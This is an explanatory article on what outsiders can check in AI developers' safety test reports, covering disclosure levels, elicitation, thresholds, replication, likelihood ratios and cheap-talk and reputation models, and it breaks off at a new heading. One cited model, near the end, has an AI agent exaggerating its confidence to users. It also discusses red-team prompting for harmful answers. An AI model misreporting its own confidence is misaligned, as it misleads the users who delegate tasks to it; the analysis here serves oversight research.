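# What outsiders can check in AI developers' test reports: conclusions, methods, raw results and model access

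## What do AI developers publish about their tests, and what does it mean to check it?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release. Some tests measure ordinary skills such as coding, and others measure abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. People in the field call all these tests evaluations, and they call the tests for severely harmful abilities dangerous capability evaluations. The developer then usually publishes a document about what it did and found, called a "model card", "system card" or "model report". These names are interchangeable. For example, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses one in its title and another in its introduction. These documents can be very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1,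 two versions of one model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages.

Developers publish test reports partly because they have promised to and partly because of new laws and codes. Anthropic commits in its safety policy to test its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish the findings. It keeps a separate compliance framework for a California statute and a European Union code of practice. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, critics accused it of breaking commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit, Fortune (2025) reported. There is also a scientific case for publishing. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that thorough documentation helps governments avoid both too much caution and too little, and lets other evaluators find mistakes.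 They also complain that developers write model reports like scientific papers but often leave out basic details of method.

### One test from start to finish

A score in a model report results from a long series of choices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, covers most of them in the order evaluators make them. TroubleshootingBench, a test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), can illustrate that order. The card is the report for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

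Developers choose tasks according to what they want to know. OpenAI, for example, wanted to know whether its model could meaningfully help a novice to create a known biological threat. It suspected that one of the main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, including working out why an experiment has failed. So it asked scientists with PhDs to write down procedures they had used themselves, with three questions about each. Each question introduces a realistic mistake and describes the failed result, and the model has to find and correct the mistake. After independent review, the company had 52 procedures and 156 questions. The procedures are not available online, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

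The next element is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, a computing budget and extra training to draw out a model's best performance. A badly worded prompt can make a capable model look weak. Adjusting the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score can make a model look stronger than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ranks this among the most common and most damaging mistakes, and advises evaluators to set aside separate questions, typically 20–30% of the total, for the final measurement. Even careful elicitation may miss some of a model's ability, and OpenAI describes its scores as a lower bound because more prompting or training could bring out more.

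The evaluators then run the test, preferably several times per question, because a model's answers vary from run to run. They vary even with the setting that controls randomness at zero, partly because of how a provider's servers group requests.

A short program can grade a multiple-choice test, but short written answers need a human expert or a second AI model with a marking scheme. Refusals are harder to grade. OpenAI trains its models to decline some dangerous biology questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. The company therefore publishes two averages for TroubleshootingBench, 48.44% as graded and 63.46% with every refusal counted as a success. (The lower figure works out at 75.6 questions out of 156, so it presumably averages several runs or includes part marks.) Scores also depend on how evaluators combine repeated attempts. Counting a question as solved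 if any of five attempts succeeds will give a higher score than taking the mean.

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's score with those of twelve experts with PhDs who took the same test. It set its threshold at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the model exceeded it however refusals were counted. Another OpenAI test had 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80%. There, the result depended on how refusals were counted. The model scored 63.33% as graded and 90% with refusals counted as successes.

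Companies also set different thresholds. On a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, OpenAI's threshold is 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of experts, while Anthropic's is 22.1%, the experts' average. Both companies' September models scored above 55%, so the difference didn't affect either result, but a model that scored 25% would have been above Anthropic's threshold and below OpenAI's.

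In the last step, the developer reaches a verdict. GPT-6 Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests that OpenAI uses for this question. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat the model as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which brings extra safeguards. It added that two of the three tests the model passed may have become too easy to be informative. The verdict therefore depends partly on judgement, and another developer could have weighed the same four scores differently.

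### Four kinds of disclosure

A person outside the company sees only as much of this process as the developer publishes. Take an invented case. A developer gives its new model a laboratory troubleshooting test of 200 questions. The model answers 88 correctly, or 44%. Its predecessor managed 70, or 35%. The developer's danger threshold is 50%, and it reports that the new model is below the threshold. (The figures describe no real model, although by coincidence OpenAI's o3 and o1 scored 44% and 35% on a real virology test discussed by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*)

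The least that the developer could publish is a bare conclusion, meaning a verdict without the method or results behind it:

> The new model is below our danger threshold for laboratory troubleshooting.

Adding the figure of 44% would make the sentence more precise, but a reader would still not know what the model got 44% of.

Method disclosure covers what the developer tested and how: the tasks, elicitation, grading, baselines and thresholds. The average scores usually come with it.

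> Laboratory scientists wrote 200 short-answer questions. The model answered each question once, with its refusal training removed and no internet access. Two scientists marked every answer right or wrong using a written answer key. Before testing, we set the danger threshold at 50%, the average score of ten working scientists. The new model scored 44% and its predecessor 35%.

Per-task results are the separate scores from which the developer calculated those averages:

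> Question 1: new model right, predecessor right. Question 2: new model wrong, predecessor right. Question 3: new model right, predecessor wrong. (And so on, to question 200.)

For each line, the developer could attach a transcript, the full record of what the model was given, wrote and did on that question.

Finally, the developer could give outsiders the means to run the test again:

> Any researcher can use the exact version of the model that we tested, with the same settings, and can download the 200 questions.

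A developer that offers access to a model has not necessarily published its conclusions, methods or raw results. In early April 2025 people could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google had published no safety report on it. Anthropic has done nearly the reverse with Claude Mythos 5.1. It describes its tests at length, but lets only vetted people and organisations use that version directly. Everyone else gets Fable 5.1, which is the same model behind stricter safeguards. Anthropic ran some of the biology tests on an earlier copy of the model with its harmlessness safeguards removed, rather than on either of these versions. A developer could also publish raw results without methods, such as a spreadsheet marking 200 answers right or wrong with no description of the questions, though there seems little reason to.

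To rerun a test, a researcher needs the questions and settings as well as access to the right version of the model. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a highly detailed report may not make replication possible, because the developer may have used private models, tools or tests.

### What checking involves

People who say that they have "checked" a developer's claim may have done any of several things, and each of them needs different material.

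They may have asked whether the conclusion follows from the results. In the invented case, the score of 44% is below the 50% threshold, but the developer cares about the model's general ability, and another 200 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of scores they could expect from similar sets of questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. The same calculation for 88 out of 200 gives about 37% to 51%, so the threshold is just inside the range. "Below our danger threshold" is therefore less secure as a statement about the model than as a statement about its score on this test. A reader can work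 this out from the score, the threshold and the number of questions alone.

A developer can report a poor test in full detail, so McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard is for grading the reporting, not the test. For example, Anthropic runs a SecureBio test to see whether its models can design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of DNA suppliers. Anthropic says that the automatic grader may reject some approaches that would work and may pass designs that would never produce a functioning virus, and it plans to drop the test. An outsider could not have learned this from the scores. Judging a test takes knowledge of the tasks and the grading, and usually some knowledge of biology.

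Recomputation means redoing the scoring and statistics from published results without using the model. With the 200 separate results, an outsider could count the 88 correct answers, confirm the 44% and recalculate the interval. This catches arithmetic errors and odd choices of average, but not faults in how the test was run, because those are already in the data.

Replication means running the test again on the model and comparing the results. OpenAI corrected its model report for GPT-6 Astra nineteen days after publication because it had misconfigured a set of health evaluations. Recomputing the results from the original data would have reproduced the wrong numbers, but an independent run with the proper configuration could have exposed them. Replication can still miss flaws in the test itself, because a bad test will give the same misleading result when it is run again.

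Published test results rarely include enough detail for someone else to rerun the test. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results and grouped them into some 50,000 combinations of model, test and scoring rule. In 96.5% of the combinations, at least one setting needed for a rerun was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a score. Different organisations had measured the same thing in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% cut-off. Some of those differences will be due to chance, because the cut-off ignores random variation, and most of the collection concerns general skills rather than dangerous ones. Still, the scores differed this much in about half the cases, which is a reason not to treat an unrepeated score as settled.

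### Who does the checking

What people can check also depends on their relationship to the developer. An outsider here is someone who has no job or contract with the developer and no privileged access to the model. Most academics and journalists are outsiders, and so are rival companies. They can use only what the developer has published and whatever version of the model is on sale.

A third-party evaluator, such as SecureBio, is an outside organisation to which a developer gives special access. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions so that the testers could see more of what the model could do. Some evaluators now work inside the companies with access close to that of staff. Third-party evaluators mostly supplement the developer's own testing rather than replace it. Anthropic, for example,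 ran most of the evaluations of its September models itself.

Some government institutes also test models themselves, and some developers share details with government institutes that the public never sees. ISED recommends this approach, with general information available to everyone and sensitive material shared only with trusted bodies. It also asks all evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, because a tester who depends on a company for access or income could lose it by annoying the company.

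The difference in access can produce different results from the same test. Suppose a third-party evaluator runs the 200 questions with the filters off and records a score of 44%. An outsider who runs them on the public version may record a lower score because the filters block thirty of the questions. Neither has made a mistake, but the outsider has not replicated the test.

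## What can an outsider check when only the conclusion is published?

An outsider who has only the sentence from the invented case, that the new model is below the danger threshold, cannot recompute or rerun anything. They can still ask whether the sentence could have been false and whether it fits what the developer has published elsewhere. If the developer adds even one or two figures, the outsider can also do some simple arithmetic.

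### Checks on a verdict and a few figures

If the developer set its threshold at 50% before testing, a score of 55% would have contradicted the verdict, but if it chose the threshold after seeing the score, no score could have. A reader can't tell from the published sentence which happened. Real verdicts can be even vaguer. In its report on o3 and o4-mini, two models from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that neither could "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking exercises. o3 completed 59% of the exercises when given twelve attempts at each, and OpenAI did not say in the report what share would have been sufficient. Anthropic was more exact in its February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its threshold was an average pass rate above 50% over ten runs on 42 hard software tasks, so a reader knows what result would have counted against the verdict.

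Outsiders can also compare published reports with one another. Anthropic (2025) admits in the changelog of its Claude 4 report that it printed wrong figures for one coding test. It had published the right ones in a later report on 5 August but didn't correct the original until 2 September, so for four weeks anyone who read both could have seen the conflict. Not every mismatch is an error. OpenAI's o3 report gives the human average on SecureBio's virology questions as 40%, while the expert average that Anthropic now uses as a threshold is 22.1%. The question format probably explains much of the gap, because OpenAI's version asked for a single answer, whereas the version in Anthropic's 2025 report required every correct option and no incorrect ones.

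An outsider can check whether a published percentage is possible for the stated number of tasks. If a model answers 200 questions once each and every answer is marked right or wrong, its score must be a multiple of 0.5%. A score of 44% is possible (88 correct answers), but 44.3% is not, unless the developer averaged several runs or gave part marks. The check works best on small tests, because with 100 questions or more, any score rounded to a whole percentage is possible.

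Anthropic's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly pass an arithmetic check. The model solved an average of 9.65 of the 42 software tasks over 20 runs. That is exactly 193 passes out of 840, or 23%, which matches Anthropic's summary. The company gives 13 out of 23 as 56% and 4 out of 13 as 30%, but these round to 57% and 31%, so it seems to have dropped the decimals. The model's score of 69.7% on a virology test with 13 subtasks can't be a simple count from one attempt, because nine out of 13 is 69.2% and ten is 76.9%.

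The same arithmetic can expose a threshold that no model could reach. Anthropic ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without. It took a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant extra risk, and 2.8-fold or less as acceptable. But the unaided participants averaged 24% in one group and 27% in the other, and five times those scores is 120% and 135%. The lower line was within reach, at roughly 67% and 76%. Aided participants averaged 50% and 57%, about 2.1 times the unaided scores, so the verdict did follow from the line that mattered. (Anthropic had derived both lines for a more realistic kind of trial and borrowed them for this one.)

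These checks would not stop a dishonest developer, who could easily invent a number that divides properly. They mostly catch accidental errors and unexplained choices.

### Stein-Perlman's critique

A report can pass all these checks and still give little reason to believe its conclusion. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish test results, which often look strong, and then conclude that the model isn't too dangerous. He said they usually don't explain why the results indicate safety or what results would have changed their minds. He also argued that weak elicitation makes the models look less capable than they are, and that outsiders can't tell by how much.

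Stein-Perlman's leading example is OpenAI's o3. The company concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but had not reached its "High" danger level. It published results from four biology tests. According to Stein-Perlman, o3 did well on the first and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three, so the results do little to rule out a dangerous ability.

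That summary is too strong. o3 beat the human average on SecureBio's virology questions. But on 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, every version of the model scored below the 54% that experts reached by consensus, and only one version, with web browsing and without refusal training, beat the median expert's 42%. On the last test, about practical know-how, o3 beat the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but not the consensus (80%). Whether o3 outperformed the experts therefore depends on the baseline. Stein-Perlman's main point still holds, because OpenAI didn't say which of these baselines mattered for its verdict. A reader who took the median expert as the threshold for danger and one who took the consensus could reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

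An outsider who has the component results can sometimes redo the step from those results to the conclusion. Lawrence Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* did this in 2024 for an OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan biological attacks. OpenAI had split the task into five stages and reported no statistically significant effect. It had applied a correction meant for separate hypotheses, which made the significance threshold five times as strict. Chan argued that the stages were parts of one task and that adding them together gave a significant effect for people with some expertise. He also thinks that specific claims about test scores are almost always correct and that the headlines are what mislead readers. If so, a developer that publishes only its conclusion gives outsiders the least reliable part of the report.

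Stein-Perlman's criticism of Anthropic is about elicitation, or how well a test draws out what a model can do. On four research-engineering tasks from METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic reported scores of about 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for its predecessor, where 1 is the score of an expert's solution. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the predecessor on the same tasks. So the choice of tester made about ten times as much difference as the change of model. Anthropic said that the scores were not directly comparable because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allowed that there might be a good reason. If he is right, Anthropic's low scores are poor evidence of what the models couldn't do.

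He also objected that Anthropic and OpenAI gave models one attempt per task in this area. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. When Google DeepMind rescored its own test to allow several attempts, the result rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

Anthropic's average on the 42 software tasks doesn't show how many of them the model solved at least once. The 193 passes could have come from just ten tasks, nine solved in all 20 runs and one in 13, or from all 42, each solved four or five times. The share solved at least once could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 100%. Anthropic had defined the worrying ability as doing a majority of such tasks *reliably*, and the average is the right measure of that. Reliability matters less when a user can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one, as programmers often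 can by running tests.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether the tests overstated or understated the models' abilities. One defended thresholds that Stein-Perlman had called absurdly high, arguing that the tests don't require long-term memory or continual learning, so a model can pass them and still fail at the real task. Another said that the companies' hacking tests understated the models' abilities, because Claude Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software flaws. Stein-Perlman wondered how much any of this mattered, since he didn't expect test results to change companies' decisions much.

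### What the developers said, and what they changed

Anthropic described its software and research tests as a way to rule danger out. A model that fails most of a varied set of hard tasks is unlikely to speed up AI research greatly, but a model that passes may still be unable to do so. On this view, a high score is a reason to look further but doesn't prove danger. This is a fair answer to anyone who takes "beats experts on a test" to mean "can help build a weapon". But a developer that calls a model safe after a high score needs some other argument, because the test can no longer rule danger out. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet report, Anthropic said one set of biology questions was no longer valid for that purpose. Stein-Perlman noticed that in the next report the company said its models were below the threshold on that test, without mentioning its earlier remark.

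Anthropic withheld certain biological thresholds and results because it considered them too sensitive to publish, but said that it gave its full assessment to outside testing partners.

Both companies also warned that their conclusions might soon change. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and OpenAI expected its models to cross the High threshold in the near future. In May 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities. In July, five weeks after Stein-Perlman's post, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat its new agent as High in biology and chemistry. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as precautionary.

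This kind of verdict needs much less support, because the developer only has to show that it has applied the safeguards, not that the model lacks the ability. By 2026 this approach had become common. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", its label for a level of chemical and biological ability. In its report on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic described the release decision as a choice among sets of safeguards.

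In some cases, developers now explain more of how they get from results to a verdict. In its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave a threshold for each of the four biology tests behind its verdict, which it had not done for o3. It still had to use judgement to weigh the mixed results. When OpenAI rates a model High, it also implies that the model falls short of Critical, the level above, which is another claim about what a model can't do. These examples come from two companies and mostly concern biology, so they don't show that developers in general now explain their verdicts better.

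### Why "can" is easier to establish than "cannot"

Developers can much more easily support a claim that a model *can* do something, because they can sometimes show the result. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by its model that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, explains that the hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's model found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*.

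The company also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. An outsider can run this check without trusting OpenAI or having access to its model. A person still has to read the formal statement to confirm that it means what the announcement claimed. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, did so the next day and found that it correctly stated the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. He also worked out that on any input that would fit in a computer's memory, the new method is just an exhaustive search. Other researchers soon posted simpler proofs, so the theorem no longer depends on anything OpenAI wrote. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes one of them, an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

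Outsiders can't tell from a correct proof how often the model fails at such problems, how much help it had, or even whether a model wrote it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits a second refutation to an internal research model, and readers have to take the company's word for that. When OpenAI announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow, Scientific American reported that the Lean check made it almost certain that the proof was correct. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method he and a colleague were using. OpenAI denies this, and outsiders can't resolve the dispute by checking the proof.

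Few abilities produce results that are easy to check. A program that passes its tests is fairly easy to check, and so is a working break-in to a computer system, although publishing one may be dangerous. To check advice on a failed laboratory experiment, an expert must judge it or somebody must repeat the experiment. Outsiders can check a result only if the developer shows it. A reader who said that Claude Sonnet 4 could find unknown software flaws had not yet disclosed any, so others could not check the claim.

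The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was itself a claim that something couldn't be done, and it lasted 27 years. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old list of reasons for believing similar conjectures. One reason is that many people have tried and failed to find a fast method, with the caveat that this is "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting.

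Most safety verdicts rest on failures of this kind. A single success shows that a model can do a task, but showing that it cannot would require every combination of prompt, tools, budget and luck to fail, and testers can try only some of them. If a model fails all 200 attempts at a task and the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (the 95% upper confidence limit, roughly three divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would have a 78% chance of at least one success. This limit applies only to the testers' set-up, and a better prompt or tool could raise the rate.

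Developers can better support a claim that a model can't do a dangerous task by narrowing the claim, for instance to a stated budget and set of tools, or by testing something easier that the task requires. Anthropic was concerned about software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, but some of the 42 it tested may have taken little more than an hour. If a model failed those shorter tasks after a fair attempt to elicit its abilities, that would be good evidence that it would also fail the longer ones. An outsider who sees only the conclusion can't judge whether the attempt was fair.

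Outsiders can, however, overturn such a claim with a single good result. Meta once concluded from low scores on its hacking tests that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Stein-Perlman reports that when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. He doesn't think the model was dangerous, but Meta's tests didn't justify that conclusion.

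## How much should a reader learn from a report that cannot be checked?

Most readers will never be able to overturn a developer's verdict, but they still have to decide how far to believe it. That depends on how likely the developer would be to publish the same verdict if it were wrong. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the developer would publish the verdict if it were true, divided by the probability that it would publish the verdict if it were false. If the ratio is 10, the developer is ten times as likely to call a safe model safe as to call a dangerous one safe. If the ratio is 1, the developer is equally likely to call either model safe, so the reader learns nothing from the verdict about whether the model is safe.

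### A worked case

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the new model in the invented case is dangerous. Suppose also that 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones score above the threshold on the laboratory test. When a model scores below the threshold, the developer reports "below threshold". When it scores above, the developer still reports "below threshold" with probability *m*, through error, a lenient reading of the results or deceit.

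If 200 of 1,000 such models are dangerous, the test flags 180 of the dangerous models and misses 20. It flags 40 of the 800 safe models and clears 760. If the developer always reports honestly (*m* = 0), it publishes 780 reassuring reports, 20 of them about dangerous models. The chance that a model with such a report is dangerous is therefore 20 in 780, or about 2.6%. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. Safe models get a reassuring report 95% of the time and dangerous models 10% of the time, so the ratio is 9.5, and the report raises the odds of safety from 4:1 to 38:1.

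If the developer hides half of its flags, 110 of its 890 reassuring reports concern dangerous models, or about 12%. If it hides all of them, every model gets a reassuring report, and the reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous stays at the original 20%.

| Share of dangerous models the test flags | Chance that the developer buries a flag (*m*) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a "below threshold" report |
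|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 9.5 | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.7% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.8 | 12% |
| 90% | 1 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 50% | 0 | 1.9 | 12% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 16% |

If the developer buries even one flag in ten, the remaining risk nearly doubles, from 2.6% to 4.7%. A better test can't fully make up for this, because a dangerous model will get a reassuring report at least a fraction *m* of the time, however good the test is. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1/*m*, which is 10 here.

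A reader won't know *m*, but needs only its average value to interpret a single report. For example, a reader who thinks a developer is as likely to always report its flags as to never report them should use 0.5.

This calculation is a special case of a formula in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026). The reader in that paper follows the ordinary rules of probability but assumes that each message comes either from the process the source describes or, with some probability, from a different process that the reader suspects. Under this formula, a distrustful reader should be warier of good results that are hard to achieve. Suppose the developer uses a much stricter test, which only 9.5% of safe models and 1% of dangerous ones pass. A fully trusting reader learns as much from a pass as before, because the ratio is still 9.5. But if *m* is 0.1, the ratio drops to 1.7,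 because more than half of the reassuring reports now come from buried flags.

### Two things the reader doesn't know

Two rows of the table end at 12%. In one, the test is good but the developer hides half of its flags. In the other, the developer reports every flag but its test misses half of the dangerous models. A reader who has only the verdict can't tell these situations apart, and checking for each takes different evidence. A description of the method helps a reader judge the test. Separate results and transcripts mostly help show whether the developer has reported the test faithfully, and an independent evaluator who has seen them could vouch for the developer's report. A researcher who can rerun the test doesn't have to rely on the developer's account of the score.

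The quality of a test can make an enormous difference. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies likelihood ratios to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers. Suppose that an unacceptable model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 and an acceptable model to one in 200. If a model gets through 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio in favour of "acceptable" is about 14. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same clean result has a ratio of only 1.3. A reader who started at 20% would end at about 2% in the first situation and 16% in the second. (Kaur assumes that the prompts are roughly independent of one another.)

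A skilled attack can distinguish acceptable models from unacceptable ones in far fewer attempts. If it succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unacceptable one. For the rarer harms, Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence. But if an attack succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, the reader learns nothing from a failure about whether the model is acceptable, however high the attack's success rate.

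Nobody knows what the 90% and 5% in the worked case would be for real tests of dangerous capabilities. To measure them directly, a developer would need models already known to be dangerous or safe. So even an honest developer is partly guessing at how much its own test result means.

### Cheap talk

So far *m* has been a fixed number, but a developer chooses its words knowing how readers are likely to react, and readers know this. Economists model this as "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and that the listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model.

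In the model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender can be a developer who knows how safe its AI system is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The receiver can be a regulator or customer who decides how much freedom to give the system, also from 0 to 1. Before getting the message, the receiver considers every level of safety equally likely.

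A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the simplest version, which economists call the uniform-quadratic example. If the true safety is *t*, the receiver wants to choose *t*, while the developer wants the receiver to choose *t* + *b*, where *b* is the developer's bias and is known to both sides. Each side loses the square of the distance between the decision and its own ideal.

A receiver can't rely on exact reports if the developer has even a small bias. Suppose that *b* is 0.05 and the receiver believes whatever figure the developer gives. A developer whose model has a safety of 0.60 will claim 0.65, because it will then get exactly the decision it wants. A receiver who expects this will subtract 0.05, which gives the developer a reason to add 0.10, and so on.

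Vaguer messages can survive because a developer can then exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may get it more freedom than it wants. With a bias of 0.05, the developer can credibly send at most three distinguishable messages:

- "Low" means that safety is below 2/15, or about 0.13. The receiver chooses the midpoint, 0.07.
- "Medium" means that it is between 2/15 and 7/15, or about 0.47. The receiver chooses 0.30.
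- "High" means that it is above 7/15. The receiver chooses 0.73.

At a cut-off, the developer must be indifferent between the messages on either side. When safety is 7/15, the developer wants a decision of about 0.52, which is halfway between the decisions that follow "medium" (0.30) and "high" (0.73). If safety is a little lower, it prefers to say "medium", and if it is a little higher, "high". For the developer to be indifferent at every cut-off, each category has to be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.2. The three lengths must also add up to 1, so they are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15.

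A fourth category would fit only if the bias were below 1/24. Between 1/12 and 1/4, at most two categories fit, and at 1/4 or more no message carries any information. Even when messages can be informative, there is also a stable outcome in which the receiver ignores everything the developer says. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that outcomes of this form exist, but confirmed the theorem.

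The most flattering message, "high", is also the vaguest because it covers more than half of the scale. With a bias of 0.05, the three messages still remove about 81% of the receiver's average squared error. With a bias of 0.2, the developer can only say whether safety is above or below 0.1, which removes 27% of it.

The bias here is how much more freedom an AI developer wants for its model than a reader with the same information would give it. It could come from the prospect of sales or fear of falling behind a rival. A developer who sincerely worries less about the risks than its readers do has the same reason to exaggerate, so the bias needn't involve bad faith. Nobody has measured this bias for any AI company, so 0.05 is only an illustration.

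The theoretical model also assumes that the developer wants more caution when its AI is more dangerous. That is plausible if the developer fears a disaster or a lawsuit. But a company that wants permission to release its AI however dangerous it is doesn't share this interest with its readers. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) shows that a sender with this kind of motive can't persuade a rational reader with messages that are free to send and can't be checked. If a claim did make readers more favourable, the sender would make it every time, and readers would learn to ignore it.

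Unlike the developer in the model, real developers also don't know exactly how safe their AI systems are, and readers don't know exactly how biased the developers are. The most important difference is that a false report may eventually harm a real developer.

### Discovery and penalties

Suppose a developer can release its model early and gain $500 million by concealing a worrying test result. If the chance of discovery is 5%, discovery has to cost the developer more than $10 billion for concealment to lose money on average. If the chance is 50%, just over $1 billion is enough. Making discovery more likely can therefore deter concealment as much as raising the penalty. The cost could come from a fine or from lost customers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, a 2025 game-theoretic paper, models the loss of customers. In its model, journalists monitor developers' safety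 practices and inform users, who can then refuse the product.

Proving that a developer lied is often hard. Showing that a verdict was wrong doesn't establish whether the developer knew it was wrong or believed the result of a weak test. Penalties for deceit don't cover honest mistakes, and it is hard to punish a developer for interpreting ambiguous results leniently.

Penalties may also leave a good deal of exaggeration in place. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender whose penalty grows with the size of the lie, for instance because an audit might expose it. Almost every sender still exaggerates. Readers expect this and discount the claims, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than it was. Senders with the best news all make the strongest possible claims, so readers can't tell them apart. As the penalties increase, claims get closer to the truth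 but never become completely honest.

A developer can also avoid lying by not running tests that might bring bad news. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) models a sender that privately chooses what to find out and then faces limits on how far it can misreport the findings. If the sender can prove news that is better than the reader expected, it influences the reader by choosing what not to learn, and doesn't deceive the reader about what it found. If it can't, there is always a possible outcome in which it learns nothing and conveys no information, and this outcome is the best one for the sender.

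Suppose that, in the worked case, a new penalty stops a developer from hiding half of its flags, but the developer responds by switching to a test that catches only half of dangerous models. The chance of danger after a reassuring report stays at 12%. A penalty for false reports is therefore much more useful if somebody can also judge the test.

### Reputation

A developer that expects to publish many more reports has a reason to keep its readers' trust. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and describes when that person would benefit from using this credibility to deceive. A trusted developer gains more from a false conclusion because readers will believe it, and the temptation is greatest when one model is worth more to the company than its future credibility. A good record is therefore weaker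 evidence when the stakes are unusually high.

After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, critics accused credit rating agencies of having been deliberately lax about complex mortgage investments. The agencies replied that they would never have risked their reputations. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested this defence in a formal model and found that it holds only under some conditions. One reason is that an agency has no record to protect on a new kind of product, and if the market for it is large enough, lax ratings can be profitable even if they hurt the agency's other business. AI developers similarly have no record to protect when they start testing for a new kind of danger.

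For reputation to be informative, readers must also find out whether past verdicts were right. If one dangerous model in twenty causes visible harm in its first year, a year without an incident multiplies the odds that a model is safe by only about 1.05. Years of releases without an incident could therefore reflect accurate verdicts or luck.

A developer's reputation for honesty may survive even a visible failure. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is about a task and earns a fee if the user hands the task over. The user is unsure how honest or how able the agent is. In this model, consistently honest reporting is not stable. If the user assumed that the agent was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without losing its reputation for honesty. Likewise, a developer whose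 model turns out to be dangerous can say that its test missed something, and outsiders will often be unable to prove otherwise.

### Bad news and admissions

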